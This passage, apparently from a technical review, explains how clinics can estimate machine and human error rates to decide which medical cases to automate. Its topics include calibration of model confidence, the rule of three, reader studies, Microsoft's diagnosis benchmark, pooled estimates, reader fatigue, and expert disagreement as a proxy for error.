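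Error predictors can also depend heavily on the kind of case they learned from. On 164 questions about common misconceptions, a small part of Alves and Vermeersch's data, the best predictor's AUC was only 0.62. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested similar predictors on medical statements written in different styles. For one language model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A simple S-shaped correction reduced the average calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because there were too few cases to fit the more flexible curve.

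### Error estimates from learning to defer

In Mozannar and Sontag's network for learning to defer, the share assigned to deferring should settle at q/(1 + q), where q is the human's chance of being right. Dividing the share by one minus the share therefore gives q. On the hard cases in the 100-case example, the share is 0.479, which gives 92%. Since q cannot exceed 1, the share should never exceed one half, but the network doesn't enforce this limit and could produce a share of 0.6, which would imply that the human has a 150% chance of being right.

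Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained the network on small photographs with a simulated expert who was good at half the categories, and 39.4% of test images gave an estimate above 1. After they capped the estimates at 1, the calibration error was still 7.58%. Their alternative uses a separate yes-or-no output for each possible answer and another for whether the human is right, which lowered the calibration error to 3.01%. On images of skin lesions, again with a simulated expert, it reduced the mismatch between predicted and actual expert error by about 70%.

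A network that outputs invalid probabilities can still correctly assign cases to the human or the machine, because it only has to score the better option higher. But a clinic that weights machine errors by a factor of λ, or puts a price on human time, needs to know how large the machine's and the human's expected errors are.

In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) traced the fault to loss functions that treat deferring as one more possible answer, and proved that every symmetric loss of this kind has it. Their method assigns probabilities to the answers and separately estimates the human's accuracy, always between 0 and 1. On a set of distorted photographs, the calibration error of the human estimate was 22.9% for the original method, 11.6% for Verma and Nalisnick's, and 8.1% for Cao and Mozannar's.

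Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that both corrections still have faults. Verma and Nalisnick's method treats each possible answer as an unrelated question, although exactly one answer is true. In Cao and colleagues' method, learning about the experts interferes with learning the answers, and the interference can grow with the number of experts. Montreuil and colleagues use one output for the answers and a separate one for each expert, which brings joint training close to estimating M(x) and H(x) separately.

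### Confidence of language models

A language model can write a confidence figure with its answer. Some models also give access to the probability of the token (the unit of text a model generates) that contains the answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures in nine models from 2024 and earlier, using 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Written confidence predicted errors poorly, with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.68. Token probabilities predicted them better, with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.87, the highest for GPT-4o.

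Written confidence has since become better calibrated on exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 medical questions. GPT-4o was right on 85.7%, with a calibration error of 0.127, while GPT-5 was right on 91.1%, with a calibration error of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5, at 90.4%, but its calibration error was 0.094. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), calibration errors ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a human tester did better than every model.

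Models with almost the same confidence can differ widely in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on reading charts and tables. GPT-5.6 had an average written confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8% confidence and was right 84.3% of the time. On much harder problems, even a strong model can greatly overestimate its chance of success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. It estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average and resolved 10.3% of them.

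Even a weak model's confidence can still be useful for selecting cases. Mariya found that answering only the 20% of English questions on which one model was most confident cut its error from 43.9% to 9.8%. Under the rule, a clinic would automate those answers only if people's error on the same questions were above 9.8%. Written confidence has been less useful for medical images. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), its AUC for an unmodified model ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 across three test sets.

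### Where calibration has to hold

The comparison rule uses M(x) to choose which cases to automate, so the estimates have to be right among those cases. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tried every confidence threshold for their eight models on images from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. No threshold kept any model's error among accepted answers to 5% or less. With a 10% limit, answers from Google's Gemma 4 12B could have been accepted for 24% of the images, and no other model's answers could have been accepted for more than 2.5%.

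Across all the images, Gemma's confidence averaged 97% when it answered "yes" and 90.5% when it answered "no", whether the answer was right or wrong. Among glioma patients, "yes" was the more reliable answer, so higher confidence went with being right, but among healthy volunteers every "yes" was wrong, so higher confidence went with error. The two sets of images also differed in more than disease, because software had removed the skull from the patients' images but not from the volunteers'. Another of the models, InternVL2.5-8B, would have looked accurate in a test on healthy people alone. It wrongly flagged only 4% of the volunteers' images but missed 58% of the abnormal images from patients.

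Calibration also has to hold within groups of patients. Suppose the model's estimated error is 5% for everyone, but its actual error is 4% for 90% of patients and 14% for the other 10%. The average is 5%, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. If human error is 6% in both groups, the rule automates every case and more than doubles the error rate in the smaller group. Boie and colleagues found that calibration also varied between medical specialties, with average calibration errors of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that deferring by confidence can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when the overall calibration error looks small.

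A model that was well calibrated on one scanner, population or type of question can be poorly calibrated on another. On the exam questions, 98.5% of Jev's answers with a probability of at least 90% were correct. When Madrid-García and colleagues gave it descriptions of 52 real patients and a list of possible diagnoses, the figure was 84.6%. In *MedJev* (2026), a decision model had calibration errors of only 0.028 to 0.063 on medical knowledge tests, but predicted that 31.2% of hospital patients would die when 2.6% did. Corrections fitted to one dataset did not reliably improve the probabilities on another. A clinic therefore has to check M(x) on its own recent cases, and check it again when the scanner, population or type of question changes.

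### The rule of three

Suppose a clinic tests a model on n cases of the kind it would automate and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence, set that probability to 0.05 and take logarithms:

> n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In Madrid-García and colleagues' study, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, gave 127 of its English exam answers a probability of at least 90%, and all 127 were correct. By this rule, the true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 3/127, or 2.4%.

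That would be low enough to justify automation if human error were 5%, but if human error were 1%, the clinic would need 300 cases without an error. If machine errors count λ times as much, it needs λ times as many cases. The breast screening programme misses cancers that most readers would have spotted in 1 in 5,000 women. Showing that a model matches this rate would take about 15,000 women without such a miss. Finding one error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two errors raise it to 6.3/n.

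The rule does not apply to a group chosen because it contained no errors. If a model errs on 4% of cases, an average of 24 correct decisions will come before the first error in a randomly ordered list. This objection applies to Raghu and colleagues' large error-free group of eye photographs, because they found where it ended by looking at errors on the same images. Setting the threshold on one set of cases and counting errors on another avoids the problem.

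The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. On the 52 patient descriptions, GPT-6 Luna gave 22 answers a probability of at least 90%, and one of the 22 was wrong. This error rate of 4.5% is nearly twice the limit from the exam questions, and with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 20%.

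## Measuring human error against known outcomes: reader studies and records of past cases

To estimate H(x), a clinic needs decisions that people made on cases whose true answers are known. It can get them from a reader study, in which researchers pick a set of past cases and ask a group of experts to decide all of them under test conditions. It can also use practice records, which show what experts decided in their ordinary work and what happened to the patients afterwards.

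A reader study collects many decisions on each case, so it can separate hard cases from weak readers. If 12 of 15 readers miss a cancer, the image is probably difficult, but if only one misses it, the problem is more likely to be that reader. Practice records usually contain only one or two decisions per case, so a radiologist who sees mostly high-risk patients may look worse than colleagues who see easier cases. But the records cover the real mix of cases, decided with the real information and under the usual time pressure. They lack the true outcome for many cases, often because of what the human decided.

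### Tests and ordinary work

Experts may perform better or worse in a test than at work, which researchers call the laboratory effect. Readers in a test may take more care because they know someone will score every answer, or less because they know no patient depends on the result. The test may also leave out information they would normally use, such as earlier mammograms.

Error rates in a test can differ greatly from those in a clinic. In the study that Mou and colleagues cite, 197 radiologists read mammograms in a workshop and flagged 17% of the healthy women even in the early morning. In Kelly and colleagues' NHS data, the first reader recalled 5.5% of all women. The readers and images were different, so test conditions may explain only part of the gap. Still, an NHS clinic that took its estimate of human error from the workshop would expect about three times as many false alarms as its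 readers give.

Reader studies in screening also need extra cancers, because a random sample of 200 women would contain only about two. Suppose half the women in a test have cancer, and the readers catch 80% of the cancers and clear 95% of the healthy women. Their error rate in the test is 12.5%. If 1% of the women at the clinic have cancer, the same readers would err on about 5.2% of them, and nearly all those errors would be false alarms. This correction assumes that readers catch and clear the same shares in both settings, but readers who find cancer so often in the test may start recalling women they would have cleared at the clinic.

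A clinic can combine the two sources by taking the overall error rate from its records and the ratio between the error rates on easy and hard cases from a test. Suppose the humans in the 100-case example err on 6% of the easy cases and 16% of the hard ones in a test. Their average error rate across all the cases is then 8%, twice the 4% in the records. Halving both test figures gives 3% and 8%, the same rates as in the original example, so the human should decide the hard cases.

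Halving both error rates assumes that the test doubled both. If the test made readers careless only on easy cases, their error rates at work could be 1% on easy cases and 16% on hard ones, which also average 4%. The model errs on 15% of the hard cases, so it should then decide those, and it would do as well as the human on the easy ones. Neither source alone would show which is true. The clinic would need records detailed enough to count errors on hard cases separately.

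### The doctors in Microsoft's diagnosis study

The rules of a test can affect its results as much as the setting does. Nori, Daswani and colleagues compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which a language model simulates a panel of physicians, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into text exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers and makes up plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. Another language model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

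Microsoft recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, to attempt the 56 most recent cases. They made 764 diagnoses and got 19.9% right. The best doctor got 41% right. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO got 85.5% of all 304 cases right, and AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 cases the doctors attempted.

The doctors were not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other outside source of medical information. The published cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. But doctors at work can look things up and ask colleagues. The doctors in the study were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists might refer such patients to specialists. The doctors had no time limit but spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case. Those who ordered more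 expensive tests tended to be right more often.

In the peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft relaxed one of these restrictions by letting doctors use textbooks and online references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors got 22% of the complex cases right without references and 36% with them, so access to references cut the measured human error from 78% to 64%. Doctors got 47% right on a separate set of more typical emergency cases. MAI-DxO scored 83% on the complex cases and 80% on the emergency ones.

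Even with references, the doctors made almost four times as many errors as the system on the complex cases. If the alternative were a generalist working alone, the comparison rule would favour the system by a wide margin on both sets. But a hospital would more likely give a difficult case to a specialist or a team, and the study has no error rate for either. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether to compare AI systems with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

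The automatic scoring is a smaller concern, because physicians who regraded 56 of the doctors' diagnoses and 56 of the system's disagreed with it on only five, and thought it too strict in four of those. A more serious problem is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had only a harmless condition, so the 2025 study could not measure how often doctors or the system would diagnose a disease the patient did not have. A primary care clinic would need that figure, because many of its patients have nothing seriously wrong.

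Microsoft is planning a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients would talk to MAI-DxO and doctors would assess them independently. The study would measure the doctors' error on the hospital's own mix of patients, with the information doctors normally have.

### Finding similar past cases

The 2025 study collected about 14 diagnoses for each of the 56 cases, which gives a rough human error rate for each. A new patient has no such set of diagnoses, so H(x) has to be estimated from similar past cases, and the estimate depends on how similarity is defined.

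The simplest method is to sort cases into fixed groups, or strata, and count the human errors in each. A breast screening clinic might group women by age, breast density and whether they have been screened before. This method assumes that all mammograms in a group are equally hard to read, and it leaves little data in each group. Four age bands, four levels of density and two screening histories make 32 groups, while a radiologist who reads the median English volume finds about 125 cancers in three years, an average of about four per group.

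Software can instead search for the past cases closest to the new one. A neural network that reads images first turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and images with similar lists are close together in its feature space. The software might find the 50 nearest past images and count how many the human got wrong. This assumes that images with similar features are about equally hard for people, which may not be true, because the network learned its features to find disease and may have left out information that doesn't help with that. Artefacts such as dust on the lens caused some of the discrepancies in Krause and colleagues' study, but a network trained to ignore dust could place a dusty photograph next to a clean one.

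Using only ten neighbours gives a very noisy estimate, but using 500 may bring in images that have little in common with the new one. Estimates are worst for unusual cases, because even their nearest neighbours are not very similar to them.

Grouping cases by the model's own score takes much less data, because only one number has to be divided into bands. CoDoC, a system that decides when to defer medical images to doctors, takes this approach. It assumes that people are equally reliable on all the cases in a band. Suppose a band contains two equally common kinds of image. The model errs on 5% of both, while the human errs on 2% of one kind and 14% of the other. The human's average is 8%, so the rule automates the whole band and the error rate is 5%. If the clinic could tell the two kinds apart, it could defer the first kind to the human and reduce the error rate to 3.5%.

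A regression can use many facts about a case at once, along with decisions from every reader. A common form is:

> log-odds that reader j errs on case x = a + b·x + uⱼ

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. The term b·x adjusts it for the features of the case, and uⱼ adjusts it for the reader. Two cases are similar here if b·x is about the same for both, even if one shows a dense breast in a young woman and the other is a blurred image from an older woman. The formula also assumes that the same features make cases harder for every reader. If one reader struggles only with dense breasts, uⱼ will raise the estimated chance of error on all of that reader's cases. Fitting a separate b for each reader would fix this, but it requires far more data.

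### How many cases it takes

Suppose a human made 4 errors on the 50 past cases most like a new one. The human's estimated error rate is 8%, the same as on hard cases in the 100-case example, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 19%. That interval includes the model's error rate of 15%, so 50 similar cases are too few to show whether the human or the model should decide.

| Errors | Similar past cases | Estimated error | 95% interval |
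|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 8% | 3% to 19% |
| 8 | 100 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| 16 | 200 | 8% | 5% to 13% |

With 200 similar cases, the interval is clearly below 15%. Hard cases make up a fifth of the total in the example, so the human would have to decide about 1,000 cases to produce 200 hard ones. A smaller gap needs many more, because the width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Halving the width takes four times as many cases.

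Estimates of sensitivity are even less precise, because only cases with the disease count towards them. A reader who saw 30 cancers and caught 24 has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with an interval of about 63% to 91%. A radiologist with the median caseload in England takes about seven months to find 24 cancers.

When each reader sees only 30 cancers, chance alone can make equally good readers look very different. If 20 readers all have a true sensitivity of 87%, the best will typically catch 29 of the 30 and the worst 22 or 23. A clinic that took those results at face value would think one reader misses 3% of cancers and another about 25%, and it might send the second reader's cases to the model.

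The best score in Microsoft's 2025 study should be read with the same caution, because the doctor who got it would probably do less well on another set of cases. The 21 doctors attempted about 36 cases each. If they all had a true accuracy of 20%, the top score would usually have been about a third. The actual top score was 41%, which suggests that some of the doctors really were better than others.

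Pooling moves each reader's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further if the reader has few cases:

> pooled estimate = (reader's correct cases + s × group average) / (reader's cases + s)

The number s depends on how much readers' true sensitivities differ. If these have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a common choice is s = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1. With a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, s is 35, so the group average gets as much weight as 35 additional cancers would. The reader who caught 24 of 30 then has an estimated sensitivity of 85% instead of 80%. If the readers differed more, s would be smaller and the reader's own record would count for more.

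Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they overrate a poor reader until enough cases build up. A reader whose true sensitivity is 70% would catch about 21 of 30 cancers and get a pooled estimate of 81%. A clinic relying on that estimate would wrongly choose the reader over a model with a sensitivity of 78%.

### Acting on the smaller estimate

Noise makes individual estimates unreliable, and it also makes the error rate expected under the rule too low on average, even if both estimates are right on average. This is because the rule always chooses whichever of the human and the model has the lower estimated error, and an estimate is more likely to be the lower one if chance has made it too low.

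Suppose a clinic divides its cases into many groups of equal size and has 50 past human decisions for each. The human's true error is 8% in every group, and the model's is known to be 10%, so the human should decide every case. But in about 21% of the groups, the human will have made at least 6 errors in those 50 decisions, an observed rate of 12% or more, and the clinic will automate those groups if it follows the rule.

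| Choice | Share of groups | Observed human error | True human error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave to human | 79% | 6.5% | 8% | 10% |
| Automate | 21% | 13.6% | 8% | 10% |

From these estimates, the clinic would expect an overall error rate of 7.2%. The actual rate would be 8.4%, slightly worse than the 8.0% it would get without automation. In the automated groups, the model seems to remove 3.6 errors per 100 cases but actually adds 2.

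The clinic can find the true error rate by testing the finished rule on cases not used in the estimates. The test would show that the gain was false, but not which groups the clinic had assigned wrongly. Pooling the groups would work better here. Together they contain thousands of decisions, and the combined estimate of human error would be close to 8%. That is below the model's 10%, so the clinic would leave every group to the human.

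Another option is to automate a group only when the whole interval for the human's error lies above the model's error. With 50 past cases and a model error of 10%, this requires at least 10 human errors. Groups with a true human error of 8% would almost never reach 10, so the clinic would avoid nearly all the wrong choices in the example. But it would also miss many groups where automating would reduce errors. If the human's true error on a group were 15%, the chance of seeing 10 or more errors in 50 cases would be only about one in five, so the clinic would usually keep deferring cases that the model handles better.

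Requiring strong evidence before automating makes sense if wrongly automated cases do more harm than wrongly deferred ones, or if the decision to automate would be hard to reverse. A clinic with too few readers for its patients has less reason to require such evidence.

### Experts with few recorded decisions

A clinic has no local record of a new reader's errors. Under the pooling formula, the estimate of the reader's error starts at the group average and moves toward the reader's own record as cases accumulate. The clinic can choose a better starting group if it knows something about the reader. In the English screening data, low-volume readers recalled more women than high-volume ones, so the average for readers with a similar annual volume is a better first guess at a new reader's recall rate than the national average.

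Learning to defer has the same difficulty, since training usually requires each expert's decisions on many cases. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) studied a single expert who had labelled only some of the training cases. Their method learns from those labels to fill in the missing ones. Tailor and colleagues (2024) designed a system that can adapt its deferral output to an expert who was not in its training data, using a small set of that expert's past decisions. Training the system still requires many decisions from other experts.

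*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) combines the two ideas. For each expert, the network receives a few past cases, each with the image, the true answer and the expert's answer. It learns which past cases are most relevant to a new image and gives them more weight when predicting whether the expert will be right.

The network then generates an artificial decision for every expert on every training image. If it predicts that the expert would be right, it records the true answer, and otherwise it picks a wrong answer at random. The artificial decisions are used to train a system like Tailor and colleagues'. Different runs started with 20 or more real decisions per expert, and the system's accuracy quickly approached that of one trained on the experts' answers to all the images.

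These experiments used simulated experts that were unusually easy to learn. The images showed everyday objects, clothing or traffic signs. On the sets with ten categories, each expert was always right on eight and always wrong on the other two, so two examples from a category are enough to tell which kind it is. Real experts differ by degrees. If one radiologist is right on 92% of some type of case and another on 85%, the first will get both of two examples right 85% of the time and the second 72% of the time. Twenty decisions provide very little evidence of which radiologist made them.

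*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a setting where the available experts can change with every case. After each decision, the system finds out only whether the action it chose was right. If it answers a case itself, it learns nothing about what an expert would have done. So once a clinic automates one kind of case, its estimate of human error on that kind stops improving and may go out of date as the staff changes.

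Dang and colleagues keep the estimates current by having the system choose at random among all the possible answers and available experts on a small share of cases. They prove a limit on how much worse the system can do than the best fixed rule of the same type. Averaged per case, this limit shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases, or about four times as many under a more favourable condition.

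A clinic could estimate human error by sending a random sample of the automated cases to human readers. This would be safer than choosing at random among all the answers, which would give some patients an arbitrary diagnosis. If the clinic automated 10,000 cases a year and sampled 1%, it would get 100 human decisions. If 3 of them turned out wrong, the 95% confidence interval for human error would be about 1% to 8.5%. A sample this small could reveal a large change in the readers' performance but not a small one.

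### Fatigue and changes during the day

A reader's error also changes from hour to hour. During the morning, the 197 radiologists' false alarms rose from 17% of healthy women to 28%. Tiredness could explain the rise, but so could differences in the people or images from one hour to the next. The readings took place in a workshop, so the change during a normal working day could be larger or smaller.

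Similar declines can happen in much simpler work. Mou and colleagues analysed records of people labelling small photographs and found nine whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. All nine had passed the attention checks. Because they were selected for their drop in accuracy, they don't show how common such declines are.

Mou and colleagues give the deferral part of their system a memory so that it can follow these changes. At each step, it receives the features of the new case and whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known answer. If the system automated the previous case, the second input doesn't change. A simpler version learns a separate deferral output for each position in the sequence, such as the tenth case of the day. It can learn that people usually tire by that point, but it can't respond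 if today's reader is tiring early.

Both versions were more accurate than ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and possible hate speech, but the experts were simulated in all three cases. Their accuracy on photographs followed the curves of real people from the labelling records, and their accuracy on X-rays followed a pattern of change over a radiologist's working week. No person received cases from the system, so the experiments did not test how readers would respond to a workload that changes with their recent performance.

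Feedback would also be hard to get in breast screening. A clinic may not learn that a reader missed a cancer until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screen, up to three years later, and confirming a false alarm takes further tests. Mou and colleagues also tested delayed, incorrect and missing feedback, but feedback delayed by months would be useless for detecting fatigue that sets in within a morning. The time of day and the number of cases read since the last break are available immediately. A clinic could add them to the regression as features and estimate their usual effect from past records.

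Fatigue changes who should decide only if it raises the human's error above the model's. Suppose all the human's error rates in the 100-case example rise by two-thirds during the morning. On easy cases, the human's error rises from 3% to 5%, but the model already decides these, with an error of only 1%. On hard cases, the human's error rises from 8% to about 13%, still below the model's 15%. The best division therefore stays the same all morning, although patients deferred to the human get worse decisions later on, and scheduling a break might help them more than a better deferral rule. If the clinic counts the model's errors four times as heavily as the human's, the model's weighted error on easy cases is 4%, so the human should decide those cases early in the morning and the model should take them over later.

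## Predicting disagreement between experts as a substitute for error

Estimating human error from known outcomes can mean waiting years. Disagreement between experts can be measured as soon as two of them have decided the same case. In England's breast screening programme, double reading records whether the two readers disagree for every woman, including the many whose true condition nobody will ever check. Disagreement is also evidence of error, because when two doctors give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong.

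### Training a model on disagreement

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction*, Raghu and colleagues trained models to predict from an eye photograph how much doctors would disagree about its grade. If p is the share of doctors who gave a particular grade, then:

> disagreement score = 1 − Σp²

The sum runs over all the grades. The score is the chance that two grades drawn at random from those recorded for the image differ. If two doctors say "mild" and one says "moderate", the score is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.44. Both draws can pick the same doctor's grade, so the score is too low when few doctors have graded an image. With two doctors per image, the score is on average half the true chance that two doctors disagree.

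The team also used the variance of the grades, numbered from 1 to 5, which gives more weight to large differences. Two doctors who give grades of 1 and 2 have the same disagreement score as two who give 1 and 5, but the variance is 0.25 for the first pair and 4 for the second.

One way to predict the disagreement score for a new image is to train a classifier to predict the share of doctors who will give each grade, then compute the score from those shares. Another is to train a model on the scores themselves, which Raghu and colleagues call direct uncertainty prediction. They proved that the classifier method overestimates disagreement if the doctors have information that the model isn't given.

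Suppose many patients have identical photographs, but half have notes that lead every doctor to refer them and half have notes that lead every doctor not to, so the doctors never disagree about a patient. A classifier that has only the photograph correctly predicts that half the decisions will be referrals, and the formula turns this into a disagreement score of 0.5, the highest possible for a yes-or-no question. A model trained directly on past disagreement scores would learn to predict 0 for these photographs.

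The proof relies on the formula being concave, which means that applying it to the average shares gives a higher score than applying it to each patient's shares and averaging the results. The excess is the sum, over all grades, of how much the probability that a doctor gives that grade varies (its variance) among patients who look the same to the model. In the example, the probability of each decision is either 0 or 1, so each variance is 0.25 and the excess is 0.5.

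The paper also gives an example in which each patient has one number, o. Half the patients have condition A and half have condition B. In both groups o is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is −1 for A and 1 for B. Doctors know o, and they diagnose A with a probability equal to the chance that the patient has A given o, which is 1/(1 + e²ᵒ). The model receives only the absolute value of o.

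| Value of o | Chance that a doctor diagnoses A | True disagreement score | Score from a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or −0.1 | 45% or 55% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 or −1 | 12% or 88% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 2 or −2 | 2% or 98% | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The curves are mirror images, so without the sign both conditions are equally likely and the classifier gives every patient a score of 0.50. Direct prediction recovers the true scores, because disagreement is the same for o and −o. In versions with four or five curves in several dimensions, neural networks trained to predict disagreement directly reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.56 to 0.69 for those that predicted it through a classifier. Direct training also did better on artificially blurred pictures, where nobody had hidden information, so the theorem doesn't fully explain its advantage.

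### Results on eye photographs

Most of the retinopathy photographs had between one and three grades, and on more than 20% of them the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a referral. Only images with at least two grades could be used as training examples of disagreement. These were too few to train a large network, so the team trained small ones on the internal summary of each image from a network that already graded retinopathy. The small networks had to identify images whose grades showed high disagreement or high variance. With two or three graders, any difference counted as high disagreement.

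| Method | AUC for disagreement | AUC for variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.734 | 0.706 |
| Improved classifier | 0.766 | 0.706 |
| Best direct model | 0.781 | 0.748 |

For disagreement, about two-thirds of the gain over the original classifier came from improving the classifier, and only a third from direct training. How much information the doctors had that the model lacked is also unclear. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, which uses similar data, Raghu and colleagues write that doctors decided each grade by looking at the photograph. If the doctors had only the photograph, the theorem does not apply to these grades.

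For the comparison rule, it matters more whether predicted disagreement also predicts error. The team tested this on photographs that had an adjudicated grade and, typically, more than ten individual grades from specialists. The best direct model had an AUC of 0.810 for identifying images where the majority of doctors differed from the adjudicated grade, compared with 0.790 for the best classifier. Among images where the majority had seen no disease, the AUCs were 0.846 and 0.813, so predicted disagreement helped find images where most doctors had missed something.

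Another test ranked the images by the share of doctors who differed from the adjudicated grade, which is H(x) for a doctor chosen at random. The best direct model's ranking had a correlation of 0.676 with this one, and a ranking based on the errors of five of the doctors had a correlation of 0.675. The model therefore ranked images by human error about as well as measuring five doctors' errors on each image would have, even though it was never trained on adjudicated grades.

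### Newer predictors

Since 2019 researchers have used larger models to try to predict disagreement, with mixed results. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries read about 50,000 chest X-rays, with 2 to 36 readers per image. The researchers then trained a vision-language model to predict how often readers would disagree about each finding. On 300 new images, readers disagreed 31.8% of the time on average, and the model predicted 36.0%.

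Average predicted and actual disagreement are close, but the predictions for individual findings are poor. The model predicted the most disagreement (39.2%) about whether an X-ray was free of any finding, where readers disagreed least (26.4%). It predicted the least disagreement (26.6%) about pneumonia, where the actual figure was 32.6%. Across the nine findings, its predictions were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Always predicting the overall average of 31.8% would have been off by only 2.5 points. These figures do not show how well the model ranks individual images, which a clinic would need.

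Predicting disagreement has barely worked on written medical material. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. A predictor based on simple features, such as answer length, had an AUC of 0.58. One based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, had an AUC of 0.485, slightly worse than chance. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement is easier to predict when experts grade standardised images. Their data were also limited, with exactly two physicians on 94% of cases, and they used only general-purpose embeddings.

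### From disagreement to error

Suppose two experts each err with probability e on a yes-or-no case, independently of each other. They disagree if exactly one of them errs. The chance that only the first errs is e(1 − e), and the chance that only the second errs is the same, so the chance of disagreement, d, is:

> d = 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If two experts disagree on 18% of one kind of case, the square root of 1 − 2 × 0.18 is 0.8, and each expert's error rate is (1 − 0.8) / 2, or 10%. When errors are rare, the error rate is about half the disagreement rate.

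A clinic needs to convert a predicted chance of disagreement before using it as H(x), the doctor's expected error. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, the predictor of human error was trained on labels that recorded only whether an image's graders had all agreed. With two graders who each err 5% of the time, such labels record disagreement on 9.5% of images, and with three graders on 14.3%. Either figure would make a model with an error of 8% look better than a doctor whose error is 5%. Using disagreement in place of error doesn't change the order of the images if they all have the same number of graders, but it makes the clinic automate too many of them.

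The equation has a second solution. If e is 90%, the experts again disagree 18% of the time, because a case that nine doctors in ten get wrong produces as much disagreement as one that nine in ten get right. A case that they all get wrong produces none. Raghu and colleagues had to allow for individual doctors' tendency to give lower retinopathy grades than adjudication does. Such errors in the same direction add less to disagreement than independent errors do.

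Allowing for shared mistakes requires one more quantity. Write b for the chance that both experts are wrong on the same case. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so:

> average error of the two experts = d/2 + b

With independent errors of 10%, b is 1%, and the formula gives 9% + 1% = 10%. If b were 5%, the same 18% disagreement would mean an average error of 14%. The average error is at least 9%, however the experts' mistakes are related. A model with an error of 6% on those cases would therefore beat the average of the two experts, and the clinic could conclude this without knowing the right answer to any case, provided it had a sound estimate of the model's error. If the experts disagreed on only 2% of cases, the clinic could not tell whether the model was better, because the experts' average error could be 1% or 20%.

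Figures from English breast screening show how large b can be. For about 10% of detected cancers, one reader catches the cancer and the other misses it. If the readers' misses were independent, each reader would miss about 5% of cancers, and both would miss the same cancer in about 1 in 40,000 women screened. The NHS estimates that 1 in 5,000 women has a missed cancer that most readers would have spotted, which is eight times that rate. One reader may have recalled some of these women before arbitration cleared them, so the excess in shared misses could be smaller.

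Experts can share mistakes without influencing each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two experts guess independently on 10% of cases and are always right on the rest. Each errs on 5% of cases, and they disagree on 5%. Applied to that disagreement rate, the formula for independent errors gives an error rate of only 2.6%, about half the true rate. The formula works only within a group of cases that are about equally hard.

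### Inferring each expert's error from patterns of agreement

When three or more experts decide the same cases, their pattern of agreement can show which of them makes the most mistakes. Suppose experts A and B disagree on 18% of yes-or-no cases, and each disagrees with C on 26%. If their errors are independent and equally likely whatever the true answer, and each expert is right more often than wrong, the only error rates that fit are 10% for A and B and 20% for C. A and C, for example, disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases.

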